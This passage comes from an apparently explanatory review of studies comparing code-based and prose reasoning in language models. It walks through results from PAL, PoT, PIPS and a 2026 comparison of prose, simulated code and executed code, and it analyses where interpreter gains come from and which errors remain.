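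Li and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without examples. They told the models to write Python if it would help, then gave them the code's output. GPT-4 scored 82% this way and 78% with prose. GPT-3.5 scored 56% with both.

### Choosing between code and prose

Code does much better than prose reasoning on some tasks and worse on others, so a system could gain by choosing between them for each problem. In *Steering Large Language Models between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning*, Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues (2024) tested several ways of making this choice with six models on 14 tasks, including multiplication, counting letters, planning robot movements, dates and logic puzzles. They chose tasks that a program could in principle solve, which should favour code.

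Their self-rating method has the model rate its confidence in solving the problem in code and in prose, then uses whichever gets the higher score. Another method has the model answer once in prose and once in code, then write a final answer based on both answers and the program's output. To calculate the scores below, Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues divided a method's success rate on each task by the best rate that any method achieved on it, then averaged the results over the tasks. They ran o1-preview, an early reasoning-trained model from OpenAI, on only five of the tasks.

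| Model | Always prose | Always code | Choice by self-rating | Both, then combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.9 | 80.3 | 86.9 | 88.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.9 | 77.4 | 76.5 | 85.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.3 | 68.1 | 59.2 | 63.9 |
| o1-preview | 81.9 | 93.3 | 75.2 | 90.2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 72.0 | 74.7 | 69.4 | 76.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 68.0 | 69.2 | 49.0 | 73.6 |
| Average | 73.9 | 77.2 | 69.4 | 79.5 |

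Self-rating helped GPT-4o, but for four of the other models it was worse than always using prose. Combining both answers did better than prose or code alone for four of the six models. GPT-4o's plain accuracy averaged 65.4% with prose, 66.6% with code and 73.6% with the combined method. Picking the better of prose and code for each task in hindsight would have given 74.4%, so the combined method got nearly all of that gain. However, the combined method needs three answers from the model instead of one, and some of the improvement may come from the extra attempts.

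o1-preview's unweighted average was 73.8% with code and 63.6% with prose. But the model scored 69.0% when it received the question with no instruction about how to answer. The instruction to use text may therefore have lowered the prose score, which could account for about half of the 10-point gain.

GPT-4o scored nearly the same overall with prose and code, but the results differed widely by task. Code raised its accuracy on multiplication from 38% to 100% and on letter counting from 71% to 100%, but lowered it on dates from 88% to 64%. In one date question, Jane quit her job on March 20, 2020, 176 days have passed, and the model must find the date one year before today. The model's program ignored the 176 days and called Python's function for today's date, which returned the actual date on the computer. In prose, the model worked out that "today" was September 12, 2020 and subtracted a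 year. Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues think that the format of code restricts how a model reasons, but a simpler cause here may be that the word "today" in the question matches the name of a Python function that does something else.

### When the model decides for itself

OpenAI's Code Interpreter lets the model decide whether to write code. With it, GPT-4o answered easy multiplications correctly in prose and very large ones correctly with code. It made its mistakes on multiplications of intermediate size, where it often used prose even though the numbers were too long for it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini began using code on easier problems and got every multiplication right. Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's errors to overconfidence in its own arithmetic.

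Telling GPT-4o to always use code fixed multiplication but not the Game of 24, in which a player must combine given numbers with arithmetic operations to make 24. GPT-4o solved 23% of these puzzles in prose and 5% when told to use code. With the standard instructions from AutoGen, a framework for building systems out of several models, it solved 88%. The difference seems to come from the kind of program. A good program tries every ordering of the numbers and every combination of operations, while a bad one contains a single guess. Running the program can't help much if the model has already done the search in prose. In one example, GPT-3.5 reasoned in prose that (6 − 1) × (4 − 3) makes 24, then wrote a program to print that expression, which equals 5.

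### Choosing with Gemini, GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini

Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025), in *Once Upon an Input*, found many programs of this kind. When they told Gemini 2.0 Flash to use PoT on algorithmic problems, more than half of its programs simply contained the answer. In one, the model counted objects in a picture in the program's comments, set two variables to 2 and 1, and had Python add them to get 3, when the correct answer was 1.

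Their own method, Per-Instance Program Synthesis (PIPS), has the model estimate ten probabilities before it tries to solve the problem. These include how likely it is that simple code can express the solution, that the first program will run, and that code will be more reliable than prose. A small statistical classifier, fitted on a fifth of the questions, uses these estimates to choose between code and prose. If it chooses code, the model first lists the relevant facts from the question in a structured form, then writes a program that takes them as input. A checker looks for faults such as syntax errors and answers written directly into the program, and the model revises the program in response. Other work, such as R1-Code-Interpreter, trains models to decide when to write code.

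Stein and colleagues tested three models on 30 tasks. None of the models is current, and one, o4-mini, was trained for reasoning. Of the tasks, 23 come from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a harder successor to BIG-Bench Hard, and the rest involve pictures, family relationships and olympiad mathematics.

The reported overall score is the harmonic mean of the task scores, which depends heavily on the lowest ones. On geometric shapes, for example, o4-mini scored 5.6% with prose and 11.9% with code, and this small improvement affects the harmonic mean more than a 20-point loss on an easier task. The ordinary averages of the same scores are quite different.

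| Model | Harmonic mean: prose | PoT | PIPS | Ordinary mean: prose | PoT | PIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10.7 | 11.5 | 20.1 | 30.9 | 29.2 | 34.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 21.1 | 29.7 | 30.5 | 36.1 | 38.8 | 40.0 |
| o4-mini | 30.4 | 34.0 | 39.7 | 48.6 | 48.1 | 53.3 |

Always using PoT scored higher than always using prose for all three models on the harmonic mean, but only for GPT-4.1-mini on the ordinary mean. PIPS scored highest on both means, beating prose by 3 to 5 points on the ordinary mean. It cost about three times as much as prose with Gemini.

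Much of PIPS's advantage comes from better programs. On the BIG-Bench Extra Hard tasks with Gemini, the full method had a harmonic mean of 20.8%. Removing the choice between code and prose lowered it to 18.3%, and removing the repeated checking as well lowered it to 12.9%. The checks helped most when they fixed programs that wouldn't run, which raised accuracy on the affected questions by 20.0 points, and programs that returned the wrong type of answer, which raised it by 16.8 points. Replacing answers that the model had written directly into the program raised it by only 5.2 points. This makes sense, because such a program is more or less a prose answer, and the prose answer is sometimes right.

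The choice between code and prose mattered on about a quarter of the questions, where only one of them gave the right answer. On these, Gemini's ratings led to the right choice 65.3% of the time. If that share of questions holds for Gemini, choosing perfectly would add about 9 more points to its accuracy. Some of that gain is probably unreachable, because code sometimes succeeded only because it was a second attempt.

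For o4-mini, the choice between code and prose mattered most in mathematics. Always using PoT raised the model's accuracy on multi-step arithmetic from 28.1% to 60.0%, but lowered it on three of the four sets of olympiad problems, from 81.2% to 70.6%, from 55.6% to 35.6% and from 66.2% to 41.9%. Many olympiad problems depend on finding an argument, and a single program is probably a poor way to look for one. PIPS used prose for most of these problems, scoring 78.7%, 54.4% and 64.4% on the three sets, and code for most of the multi-step arithmetic, scoring 63.1%.

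## Experiments that separate writing code from running it

The gains from code in the preceding studies combine the effect of writing the reasoning as a program with the effect of running it in Python. Researchers have tried to separate the two effects by removing the Python interpreter, by adding a calculator to prose reasoning, and by making the program itself worse.

### Programs that the model has to run itself

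In simulated execution, a model writes a program and then predicts its output without an interpreter. Gao and colleagues tested this by adding the final answer to the end of each program in PAL's worked examples. Codex then solved 23.2% of GSM8K, compared with 72.0% when Python ran the programs, 65.6% with prose steps and 19.7% with no steps. They concluded that PAL's main benefit comes from combining the program with an interpreter, not just from a better prompt.

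One of their example problems shows why this test was hard on simulated code. Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels for $3 each, and the question is how much money she has left. In prose, a model would write that the bagels cost $15 and that 23 − 15 = 8. The program, with shorter variable names, is:

```
money = 23
bagels = 5
price = 3
spent = bagels * price
answer = money - spent
```

Neither 15 nor 8 appears in it. A model that must give the answer straight after the last line has to do the whole calculation in one step, much as it does when it answers directly. The 23.2% therefore shows that Codex was bad at working out a program's result without writing down the intermediate values, but it is little evidence that code is a worse form of reasoning than prose.

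For a fairer comparison on GSM8K, Li and colleagues also had text-davinci-003 write out the values of the variables as it simulated the program. The table shows accuracy with worked examples from GSM8K and from other tasks.

| Method | GSM8K examples (%) | Other-task examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 16 | 14 |
| Prose steps | 63 | 55 |
| Simulated code, final answer only | 22 | 16 |
| Simulated code, with states | 45 | 41 |
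| Code run by Python | 71 | 60 |

The 22% accuracy for simulating the program in one step is close to Gao and colleagues' 23.2%, although the models differ. Writing out the states doubled accuracy, so more than half of the 41-point gap between prose and one-step simulation came from the missing intermediate results. The remaining 18 points are harder to explain, but the models may have seen far more sums worked out in prose than lists of changing variables, or they may have lost track when they had to finish the whole program before calculating anything.

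Python scored 26 points higher than simulation with states. Only the executor changed, so the difference is good evidence that text-davinci-003 made many errors executing correct programs.

Some programs also give the model few intermediate values to write out. On BIG-Bench Hard's multi-step arithmetic, text-davinci-003 scored 48% in prose, 0% when it simulated code by writing out the program's states, and 100% when Python ran the code. A program for this task can pass the whole expression to Python in one line, which would leave no intermediate values to record. On a task that follows objects as people swap them, where a program would naturally make one swap at a time, writing out the states raised accuracy from 24% to 71%, about the same as prose. Li and colleagues don't give this explanation, but if it is right, the shortest programs are sometimes the hardest for a model to simulate.

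### Prose with a calculator

A researcher can also keep the prose and correct its arithmetic, as Wei and colleagues had done by applying a calculator to the equations in a model's finished reasoning. Chen and colleagues list this method's results for Codex alongside their own for PoT.

| Test | Prose (%) | Prose with calculator (%) | PoT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 63.1 | 65.4 | 71.6 |
| AQuA | 45.3 | 45.3 | 54.1 |
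| SVAMP | 76.4 | 77.0 | 85.2 |
| TabMWP | 65.2 | 65.8 | 73.2 |

On GSM8K, the calculator removed 6% of the prose errors, while PoT removed 23%. The calculator also added only 2.7 points for GPT-3 and 1.7 for PaLM. This seems at first to contradict the simulation experiments, because if the gain from code comes from Python's exact calculation, a calculator should have helped prose just as much.

Chen and colleagues blame the calculator's rigid post-processing, which misses many of the mistakes. It can only correct calculations that it recognises. If a model writes "half of the 36 eggs is 16", the calculator may find no equation to correct. A correction can also come too late. If the model writes 3 × 12 = 38 and then says that Ann gives away half of them, which is 19, changing 38 to 36 doesn't help unless the calculator also detects that the 19 came from the 38. In a program, the second line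 would refer to the first result by name, so Python would carry the correct value forward.

On AQuA, the calculator added nothing, probably because much of the work is algebra, as in the problem about the two trains.

These explanations probably account for much, but perhaps not all, of the difference between the calculator and PoT. Code might also have reduced specification errors, which a calculator does not affect. Separating these effects would require counting the miscalculations that the calculator missed. Without that count, the 2.3 points on GSM8K are closer to a minimum than an estimate of what exact arithmetic can add.

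### Programs without names or steps

Python runs a program the same way whether a variable is called `price` or `c`. Gao and colleagues used this to test whether a program's wording affects accuracy. They replaced the variable names in PAL's GSM8K examples with single letters, giving lines such as `d = b * c` and `e = a - d`. Codex's accuracy fell from 71.8% to 59.0%, below the 63.1% they quote for prose chain-of-thought. When they kept the single letters but added comments such as "price of each bagel", accuracy rose to 69.0%.

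Python still did all the calculating, so the extra wrong answers must have come from worse programs. Codex probably mixed up what the letters stood for. The comments helped nearly as much as meaningful names, so words that link the program's values to the question seem to be important. On coloured objects and dates, removing both the comments and the names also pushed PAL below prose chain-of-thought. One complication is that single letters would have been unusual in Codex's training data, since people usually give variables meaningful names.

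Chen and colleagues ran a similar test of PoT on three datasets. They also tested a version in which the model writes one equation for the whole problem instead of a multi-step program. The prose scores come from their main results.

| Version | GSM8K (%) | SVAMP (%) | FinQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoT | 71.6 | 85.2 | 64.5 |
| PoT with single-letter names | 60.2 | 83.8 | 61.6 |
| One equation, run by Python | 45.8 | 81.9 | 58.9 |
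| Prose steps | 63.1 | 76.4 | 40.4 |

On GSM8K, having the model write a single equation scored 17.3 points lower than prose, even though Python calculated the equation exactly. Gao and colleagues got almost the same result, 47.8%, when they reduced each of PAL's programs to a single expression such as `5 + 2 + 2`. Direct answers scored only 19.7%, although they describe the single-expression result as falling to that level. Python therefore helped a great deal compared with writing no steps, but it couldn't make up for the steps that the model no longer wrote.

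On FinQA, a single equation still beat prose by 18.5 points, about three quarters of PoT's full gain. Chen and colleagues attribute the larger drops on GSM8K to its more complex questions, which involve more variables. A FinQA question may need only a subtraction and a division, so Codex could often write the right equation without breaking the calculation into steps.

The source of the gain depends on the task. On FinQA, most of it comes from Python's arithmetic, however the model writes the calculation. On GSM8K, Python's arithmetic puts code ahead of prose only if the code keeps the useful parts of prose, which are the words and the separate steps.

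### Giving a plan to a solver

In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) studied what prose steps do for a model by separating planning, such as turning a problem into equations, from execution. Models could write formal plans and carry them out better with prose steps than without them. Results were better still when an external symbolic solver carried out the models' plans. Sprague and colleagues concluded that prose steps mainly improve execution, and that a solver improves it more.

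This fits with evidence that prose steps mainly help on symbolic, mathematical and logical tasks. In 1,218 comparisons that Sprague and colleagues collected from 110 papers, prose steps raised accuracy over direct answers by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. In all other categories combined, accuracy was 56.8% with steps and 56.1% without.

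They found the same thing in their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects, as much as 95% of the gain from writing out steps came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output. If steps help mostly where there is something to calculate, it makes sense that code also does best on those tasks. This pattern also helps explain why Li and colleagues found no overall gain from Chain of Code on language tasks.

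However, the one-equation tests show that written steps also help with planning. Python calculated the answers in both versions of PoT, so arithmetic can't explain the 25.8-point gap between them on GSM8K. Cheng and colleagues also found that prose steps helped newer models write an expression, though less than they helped them calculate its value. On average, the steps do seem to help mainly with execution, but a system that skipped them and relied on a solver would still lose accuracy on problems with many parts.

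### Prose, simulated code and executed code on forty tasks

The early experiments changed several things between conditions, and most used Codex or text-davinci-003. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, designed a cleaner comparison, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. They gave each question to a model in two ways. In the prose condition, they told it to reason in ordinary language and never use code. In the code condition, it wrote a Python program, reasoned through what the program would do and then gave an answer. Afterwards, they ran the same program in Python. This produced three answers to compare:

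- prose, with the model doing everything;
- simulated code, with the model writing a program and working out its result;
- executed code, with Python running that same program.

The difference in accuracy between prose and simulated code measures the effect of writing a program, because the model carries out the steps itself in both. Any further change in accuracy when an interpreter runs the same program is due to the interpreter.

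The 40 tasks include arithmetic, sorting, string matching, geometry, finding paths through networks and hard optimisation problems. Tong and colleagues ran 1,113 questions three times each on six models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mixtral 8x22B and Codestral 2508, a model specialised in code. Accuracy averaged 17.2% with prose, 17.4% with simulated code and 48.8% with executed code.

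Writing a program therefore added 0.15 points (95% confidence interval −0.30 to 0.61), and running it added 31.5 points (29.2 to 33.7). Executed code removed 38% of the errors that the models made in prose. The advantage of running the program grew as Tong and colleagues made the problems harder, for example by adding digits to the numbers.

The pattern was similar for each model. Python added between 23.5 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 36.9 for Codestral. The effect of simulated code ranged from −1.2 points for GPT-4o-mini to 0.8 for Codestral. The two simulated-code effects may be real, since each would pass a standard significance test on its own, but they are tiny compared with the effect of the interpreter.

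### Where the 31 points come from

Tong and colleagues split the difference between simulated and executed code into two parts. Let C be the event that running the program gives the correct answer. Let e_C be the probability that the model's simulation is wrong when C happens, and let r be the probability that the simulation is right when C does not happen.

With an interpreter, the answer is wrong whenever C doesn't happen:

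error with Python = Pr(not C)

With simulation, the answer can be wrong in two ways. Either the program works and the model simulates it wrongly, or the program fails and the model doesn't recover:

error with simulation = Pr(C) e_C + Pr(not C)(1 − r)

Subtracting the first from the second gives

extra error from simulation = Pr(C) e_C − Pr(not C) r

The first term is the share of questions that only Python answers correctly, and the second is the share that only the simulation answers correctly. In the study these are 33.08% and 1.61%, and the difference is the 31.47 points that Python added. Together with the overall scores, they give the full breakdown:

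| | Simulation correct | Simulation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Python's answer correct | 15.76% | 33.08% |
| Python's answer wrong | 1.61% | 49.55% |

The top row gives an e_C of 33.08 / 48.84, or about 68%. Models that had written a working program still got the result wrong about two times out of three when they had to work it out themselves. The bottom row gives an r of about 3%, so models rarely found the right answer after writing a program that failed. Even this may overstate how often they noticed a fault in their code, because a model can ignore its program and answer from the question.

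The formula is true by definition, so the evidence that execution is the bottleneck comes from how unequal the two terms are. The bottom row shows that just over half of the programs run in Python did not give a correct answer. Most of these returned a wrong result rather than crashing.

Running the program could also involve code that the model didn't write, because the interpreter had access to PuLP, a Python library for optimisation problems. A program can describe a problem in a few lines and leave the search for a solution to PuLP. A model simulating that program has no written steps to follow for the search and must do it some other way. Part of the gain attributed to exact execution may therefore come from the library's algorithms, just as SymPy supplied the algebra for PoT.

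### The linear model

Tong and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why writing in code shouldn't lower accuracy. They represent a finished piece of reasoning as numbers in two groups. The core, B, contains everything that determines the answer. The surface, U, contains details that shouldn't affect it, such as variable names or turns of phrase. They assume that prose and code share the same core, and that

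Y = θᵀB + ε

U_prose = U_code + η

where Y is the answer, θ is a fixed set of weights, ε is random noise and η is the extra variation in prose, which has more ways to say the same thing. They further assume that U_code averages zero for any given core, that η averages zero for any given core and U_code, and that ε averages zero whatever the other values are.

Now take any linear predictor, which estimates the answer as aᵀB + vᵀU. Under these assumptions, its expected squared error splits into a part that depends only on the core, and so is the same for prose and code, and a part that comes from relying on the surface. That second part is vᵀΣv, where Σ is the matrix E[UUᵀ] and describes how much the surface varies. Since η is uncorrelated with U_code, Σ for prose equals Σ for code plus E[ηηᵀ], and therefore

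error with code − error with prose = −E[(vᵀη)²] ≤ 0

For example, suppose there is a single surface feature, with a variance of 1 in code and 3 in prose. A predictor that gives it a weight of 0.5 adds 0.25 to its error with code and 0.75 with prose. A predictor that gives the feature no weight has the same error with both, and any other weight leads to a larger error with prose.

This conclusion follows largely from the assumption that prose is code plus noise. The experiments with single-letter names give a reason to doubt that assumption, since words helped Codex write correct programs. Words may be noise to a reader who already has a correct solution, but not to a model that is still looking for one. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the result can fail if prose carries useful information or code omits some, and they present the theory mainly as a source of intuition.

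### Translating programs into prose

To test the idea outside the linear model, Tong and colleagues had a model translate its programs into prose. They then gave it the question again with the translation, with its original prose reasoning, or with neither. If code lost information that prose contains, the translations should have helped less than the original prose. They found no statistically significant difference between the two, using 1,000 questions for each of three models.

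Their more detailed results for Claude Haiku 4.5 are less reassuring. They varied the number of example translations in the prompt and used a smaller set of questions for every row except the last.

| Example translations | Question only (%) | With original prose (%) | With translated code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.7 | 55.7 | 42.4 |
| 1 | 32.7 | 55.7 | 45.8 |
| 2 | 32.7 | 55.7 | 49.6 |
| 3 | 32.7 | 55.7 | 48.5 |
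| 4 | 32.7 | 55.7 | 49.4 |
| 5 | 32.7 | 55.7 | 50.0 |
| 10 | 39.0 | 56.5 | 52.0 |

The translated reasoning scored lower than the original in every row. With five or ten examples in the prompt, it provided about three quarters of the benefit. A poor translation could explain the gap, especially since the gap shrank with more examples. But failing to find a significant difference doesn't show that there is none, and these results suggest that translating the program into prose loses some of the benefit.

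The 55.7% is also surprisingly high, since Haiku scored 23.3% in prose and 47.1% with executed code in the main experiment. The questions in the smaller set may have been easier, or a second attempt with the reasoning already written may have helped. If the second attempt explains the higher score, the main experiment underestimates what Haiku can do in prose.

### Tasks that every method failed

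Tong and colleagues also grouped the tasks by how fast a standard algorithm's running time grows with the input size, n. NP-hard problems have no known algorithm that stays fast on large inputs.

| Group | Questions | Prose (%) | Simulated code (%) | Executed code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (arithmetic) | 180 | 46.2 | 47.3 | 86.2 |
| log n (binary search) | 35 | 22.4 | 28.6 | 32.9 |
| n | 135 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
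| n log n | 68 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| n² | 297 | 10.3 | 10.5 | 38.9 |
| n² log n | 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| n³ | 37 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NP-hard | 360 | 17.6 | 16.8 | 69.7 |

Three groups scored zero with every method. They contain ten of the 40 tasks and 106 of the 1,113 questions. The n log n group includes sorting, which all six models should be able to program. A score of zero even with Python is more likely due to answers not matching the format the checker expected than to a failure of reasoning. The very low scores in the n group may have a similar cause.

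These groups don't create the advantage of executed code, which would rise from 31.5 to about 34.8 points without them. They do make the tie between prose and simulated code look more impressive than it is, because both methods score zero on them and so can't differ. The arithmetic group is a better test, since the models got nearly half of its questions right without Python. Simulated code led by only 1.0 point there, so the tie seems to hold where the methods could differ.

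More than half of the total advantage of executed code comes from the six NP-hard tasks. The average of 31 points comes from a benchmark with a lot of heavy computation and shouldn't be applied to word problems, where earlier studies found much smaller gains over prose.

### Newer models and missing answers

None of the six models was among the strongest available in 2026. Tong and colleagues therefore tried GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are stronger but no longer the newest from their developers, on 350 of the questions. They concluded that their findings generally hold for such models. Their reported percentages have different denominators, apparently because they left out answers their software couldn't parse, as they did for some of the coding models. The table adds a second calculation that counts every missing answer as wrong.

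| Model and calculation | Prose | Simulated code | Executed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, as reported | 42.6% (149/350) | 41.4% (145/350) | 54.0% (175/324) |
| GPT-5.4, out of 350 | 42.6% | 41.4% | 50.0% |
| Opus 4.6, as reported | 52.7% (174/330) | 73.4% (116/158) | 77.5% (107/138) |
| Opus 4.6, out of 350 | 49.7% | 33.1% | 30.6% |

For GPT-5.4, executed code is more accurate than prose however the 26 missing answers are scored. The gain is 7.4 points if they are all wrong and 14.9 points if they are all right. The reported gain is 11.4 points, equivalent to 20% of the prose errors.

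The figures for Opus 4.6 can't show whether code helped it. A reported gain of 24.8 points becomes a loss of 19.1 when missing answers count as wrong. Only 138 of the 350 questions have a result for executed code, and these may well be easier than the rest. The true accuracy of executed code on all 350 could be anywhere from 30.6% to 91.1%. Counting missing answers as wrong is too harsh if the model solved the problem and merely broke a formatting rule, but leaving them out is reasonable only if those questions resemble the others.

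Two coding models have the same problem to a lesser extent. Grok Code Fast 1 reportedly rose from 47.7% in prose to 56.0% with executed code, but the second figure drops to 45.4% when calculated out of 350. Qwen3-Coder rose from 30.2% to 56.2%, and most of this gain remains when both figures are calculated out of 350 (29.7% and 48.0%). The evidence that an interpreter helps is therefore strong for the six main models and fairly good for GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-Coder.

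### Why simulated code caught up with prose

Simulated code did much worse than prose in the experiments of 2022 and 2023 but matched it in Tong and colleagues' study, possibly because models have become better at following code. Li and colleagues found signs of this when they tested chat models on BIG-Bench Hard without worked examples. Simulated code trailed prose by 11 points with GPT-3.5 (45% to 56%) and by 3 points with GPT-4 (75% to 78%).

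Researchers have since begun to test and train simulation as a separate skill. *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?* (2025) describes CRUXEval as the first comprehensive benchmark for it. In CRUXEval, a model must predict a program's output from its input, or find an input that produces a given output. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) trains models on written explanations of real program runs, then uses reinforcement learning to improve their output predictions. Having the trained models check their own candidate programs by simulating them improved the correctness of their code by up to 5.5%.

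Better training can't be the whole explanation, though. If the change came mainly from new training methods, older models should have scored lower with simulated code than in prose, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored about the same with both. But Tong and colleagues found the same near-tie for GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral 8x22B, two older models from 2024. Mixtral scored 12.7% in prose and 13.2% with simulated code.

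The difference in instructions is probably more important. Gao and colleagues made Codex give its answer immediately after the program, whereas Tong and colleagues let the models reason about the program first. The tasks also differ. GSM8K questions are word problems, and prose lets a model work out the meaning and the numbers together. Finding the shortest path through a network requires a model to track changing values even in prose, much as it would when simulating code. Low scores may also hide some differences, since the models got about five questions out of six wrong with both prose and simulated code. Running Tong and colleagues' prompts on word problems would help separate these explanations.

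The models may also have written a program and then ignored it, solving the problem in prose as they would have without it. Tong and colleagues compared only the final answers, which would look the same in either case. *StepCodeReasoner* (2026) describes a training method that could be adapted to check this. The method has a model predict variables' values at marked points in a program and compares each prediction with the value Python produces there.

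## Which errors code removes, leaves and adds

A gain in accuracy is a net figure. A gain of 6 points could mean that code corrected 6% of the answers and introduced no errors, or that it corrected 16% and introduced errors in 10%. To tell these cases apart, researchers have read wrong answers by hand and altered test questions to make one kind of error more common.

### Larger numbers

To make the arithmetic in GSM8K harder without changing the reasoning, Gao and colleagues replaced one number in each question with a random number of up to seven digits. They called the new test GSM-Hard. The table shows Codex's accuracy on both versions.

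| Method | GSM8K (%) | GSM-Hard (%) | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 19.7 | 5.0 | 14.7 |
| Prose steps | 65.6 | 23.1 | 42.5 |
| PAL | 72.0 | 61.2 | 10.8 |

PAL's gain over prose rose from 6.4 points to 38.1, and the share of errors it removed from 19% to 50%. The paper's text gives slightly different scores from its table, 20.1% for prose and 61.5% for PAL, which would make the gain 41.4 points. Chen and colleagues report 61.8% for PoT on the same test, so the PAL score doesn't seem to depend on one particular prompt.

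Gao and colleagues tested whether large numbers make Codex miscalculate or set the problem up wrongly. They compared its prose answers to 25 questions, each asked with and without a large number. The reasoning was nearly identical in 16 of the 25 pairs, and they concluded that arithmetic was the main problem. Putting large numbers into the prompt's worked examples raised prose accuracy only from 23.3% to 23.8%.

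PAL's drop gives another rough estimate of how much of prose chain-of-thought's loss came from miscalculation. Python multiplies seven-digit numbers as reliably as single digits, so PAL's 10.8-point loss must come from worse programs or faults in the test. If prose lost about as much for the same reasons, miscalculation would account for the remaining 31.7 points of its 42.5-point drop, or about three quarters.

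The paper prints five of the 25 pairs, and they are less clear-cut than you would expect from the count. In one, a clear execution error, Codex had to take 5% off $3,921,772.0722. It correctly wrote that this meant 95% of the price, but gave $3,730,654.07 instead of $3,725,683.47. Another pair concerns three baskets of green food and three of red, with $2 off each red basket. With small numbers, Codex subtracted 3 × 2. When the green baskets cost $9,412,763 each, it subtracted 18 × 2, multiplying the discount by the price of a red basket instead of the number of red baskets. It also got the main sum wrong, which Python would have fixed, but Python would not have fixed the discount.

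Gao and colleagues classify a third pair, about contact lenses, as identical, although Codex ignored a 10% discount in one version and applied it in the other. The true number of matching pairs may therefore be slightly below 16.

### Nine million cars in a rink of 75

Replacing a number in a question with a random one can make the question impossible. In one GSM8K question, a bumper car rink has 75 cars, of which 12 are red. There are two fewer green cars than red ones and three times as many blue cars as green ones, and the rest are yellow. In GSM-Hard, the rink still has 75 cars, but 9,318,738 of them are red. Following the same steps gives −46,593,607 yellow cars. Codex followed those steps in prose but made an arithmetic mistake and answered −55,828,829.

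In *MARIO*, Liao, Luo and colleagues (2024) found a similar question whose solution is a negative number of cups. They argue that code-only solutions can overlook common sense, and give an example in which their own model, which mixes text with code, flags that the answer makes no sense. GSM-Hard's scoring would give no credit for this unless the model also reported the negative number.

The way Gao and colleagues made the answer key also favours PAL. PAL had solved about 71% of the original questions, and for these they ran its program with the new number to get the new answer. For most of the rest, they sampled more programs until one answered the original question correctly. They worked out only the last 50 answers by hand. A program can get the original answer right by luck. For instance, if it should multiply a number by 2 but adds 2 instead, it is still right when that number is 2.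 With a new number, the same program would put a wrong answer into the key, and PAL might well write that program again and match it. Gao and colleagues checked 25 programs by hand and found no mistakes, but if 11% of the programs were faulty, a sample of that size would still miss them all about one time in twenty.

The 38-point gain on GSM-Hard is therefore probably somewhat too high. Most of it is probably real, because the printed answers contain actual miscalculations and Codex also gained 24 points on FinQA, where people wrote the questions and answers. GSM-Hard is good evidence that code removes many execution errors when numbers are large, but it is not a reliable measure of exactly how many.

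### Wrong values and wrong logic

When Python does the calculating, most of the remaining errors should be specification errors. Chen and colleagues checked this on TAT-QA, the financial test on which PoT had gained only 7.6 points. They read 198 numerical questions that PoT had answered wrongly and sorted them by whether the program used the wrong values, the wrong logic or both.

To illustrate the categories, suppose a company's revenue was $480 million in 2018, $540 million in 2019 and $600 million in 2020, and the question is by what percentage it grew from 2018 to 2019.

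| Type of failure | Example | Answer | Share of the 198 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | (600 − 480) / 480, using 2020 instead of 2019 | 25% | 47% |
| Wrong logic | (540 − 480) / 540, dividing by the later year | 11.1% | 33% |
| Both | (600 − 480) / 600 | 20% | 15% |
| Correct after all | (540 − 480) / 480, but marked wrong | 12.5% | 5% |

Of the failures, 62% involved a wrong value and 48% involved wrong logic, with those that had both faults counted in each figure. Financial reports often list the same item for several years or several items with similar names, and writing a program doesn't help the model identify which figure the question refers to.

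Chen and colleagues don't explain why correct answers were marked wrong. Formatting differences are a common cause. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes an automatic grader that failed to match "15.0" with "15" and "3 PM" with "15:00". Such mismatches could affect code more than prose, because Python prints many whole-number results with a decimal point.

The audit covers well under half of PoT's failures on TAT-QA. With 69.0% accuracy on 1,668 questions, PoT must have missed roughly 500. Most of the failures outside the audit were presumably on questions with answers in words.

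Chen and colleagues say that wrong values are also common with prose, but they didn't sort prose failures in the same way. The audit therefore shows what kinds of error remained after switching to code, but not whether code made specification errors more or less common.

### Programs that crash or run out of time

Code adds a kind of error that prose can't have, because a program can fail to run. Tong and colleagues compared prose, simulated code and executed code on 40 algorithmic tasks, and recorded how their programs failed when Python ran them. A syntax error prevents Python from reading the program at all, while a runtime error stops it partway through, for example when it tries to access the tenth item in a list of nine.

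| Model | Wrong answer (%) | Syntax error (%) | Runtime error (%) | Out of time (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.3 | 10.1 | 1.9 | 31.8 |
| Codestral 2508 | 81.8 | 5.9 | 9.0 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 77.2 | 14.7 | 1.9 | 6.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.6 | 17.1 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72.9 | 4.6 | 19.0 | 3.5 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 60.7 | 5.0 | 32.1 | 2.2 |
| All | 70.4 | 9.3 | 11.6 | 8.7 |

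About 70% of the failed programs ran normally but returned a wrong answer. Tong and colleagues take this as a sign that the fault usually lies in what the model wrote, not in Python. The other 30% returned no answer. Executed code failed on 51% of all attempts, so at most 15% of attempts returned no answer. The true share is a little lower, because the table leaves out programs that finished but returned something the checker couldn't read.

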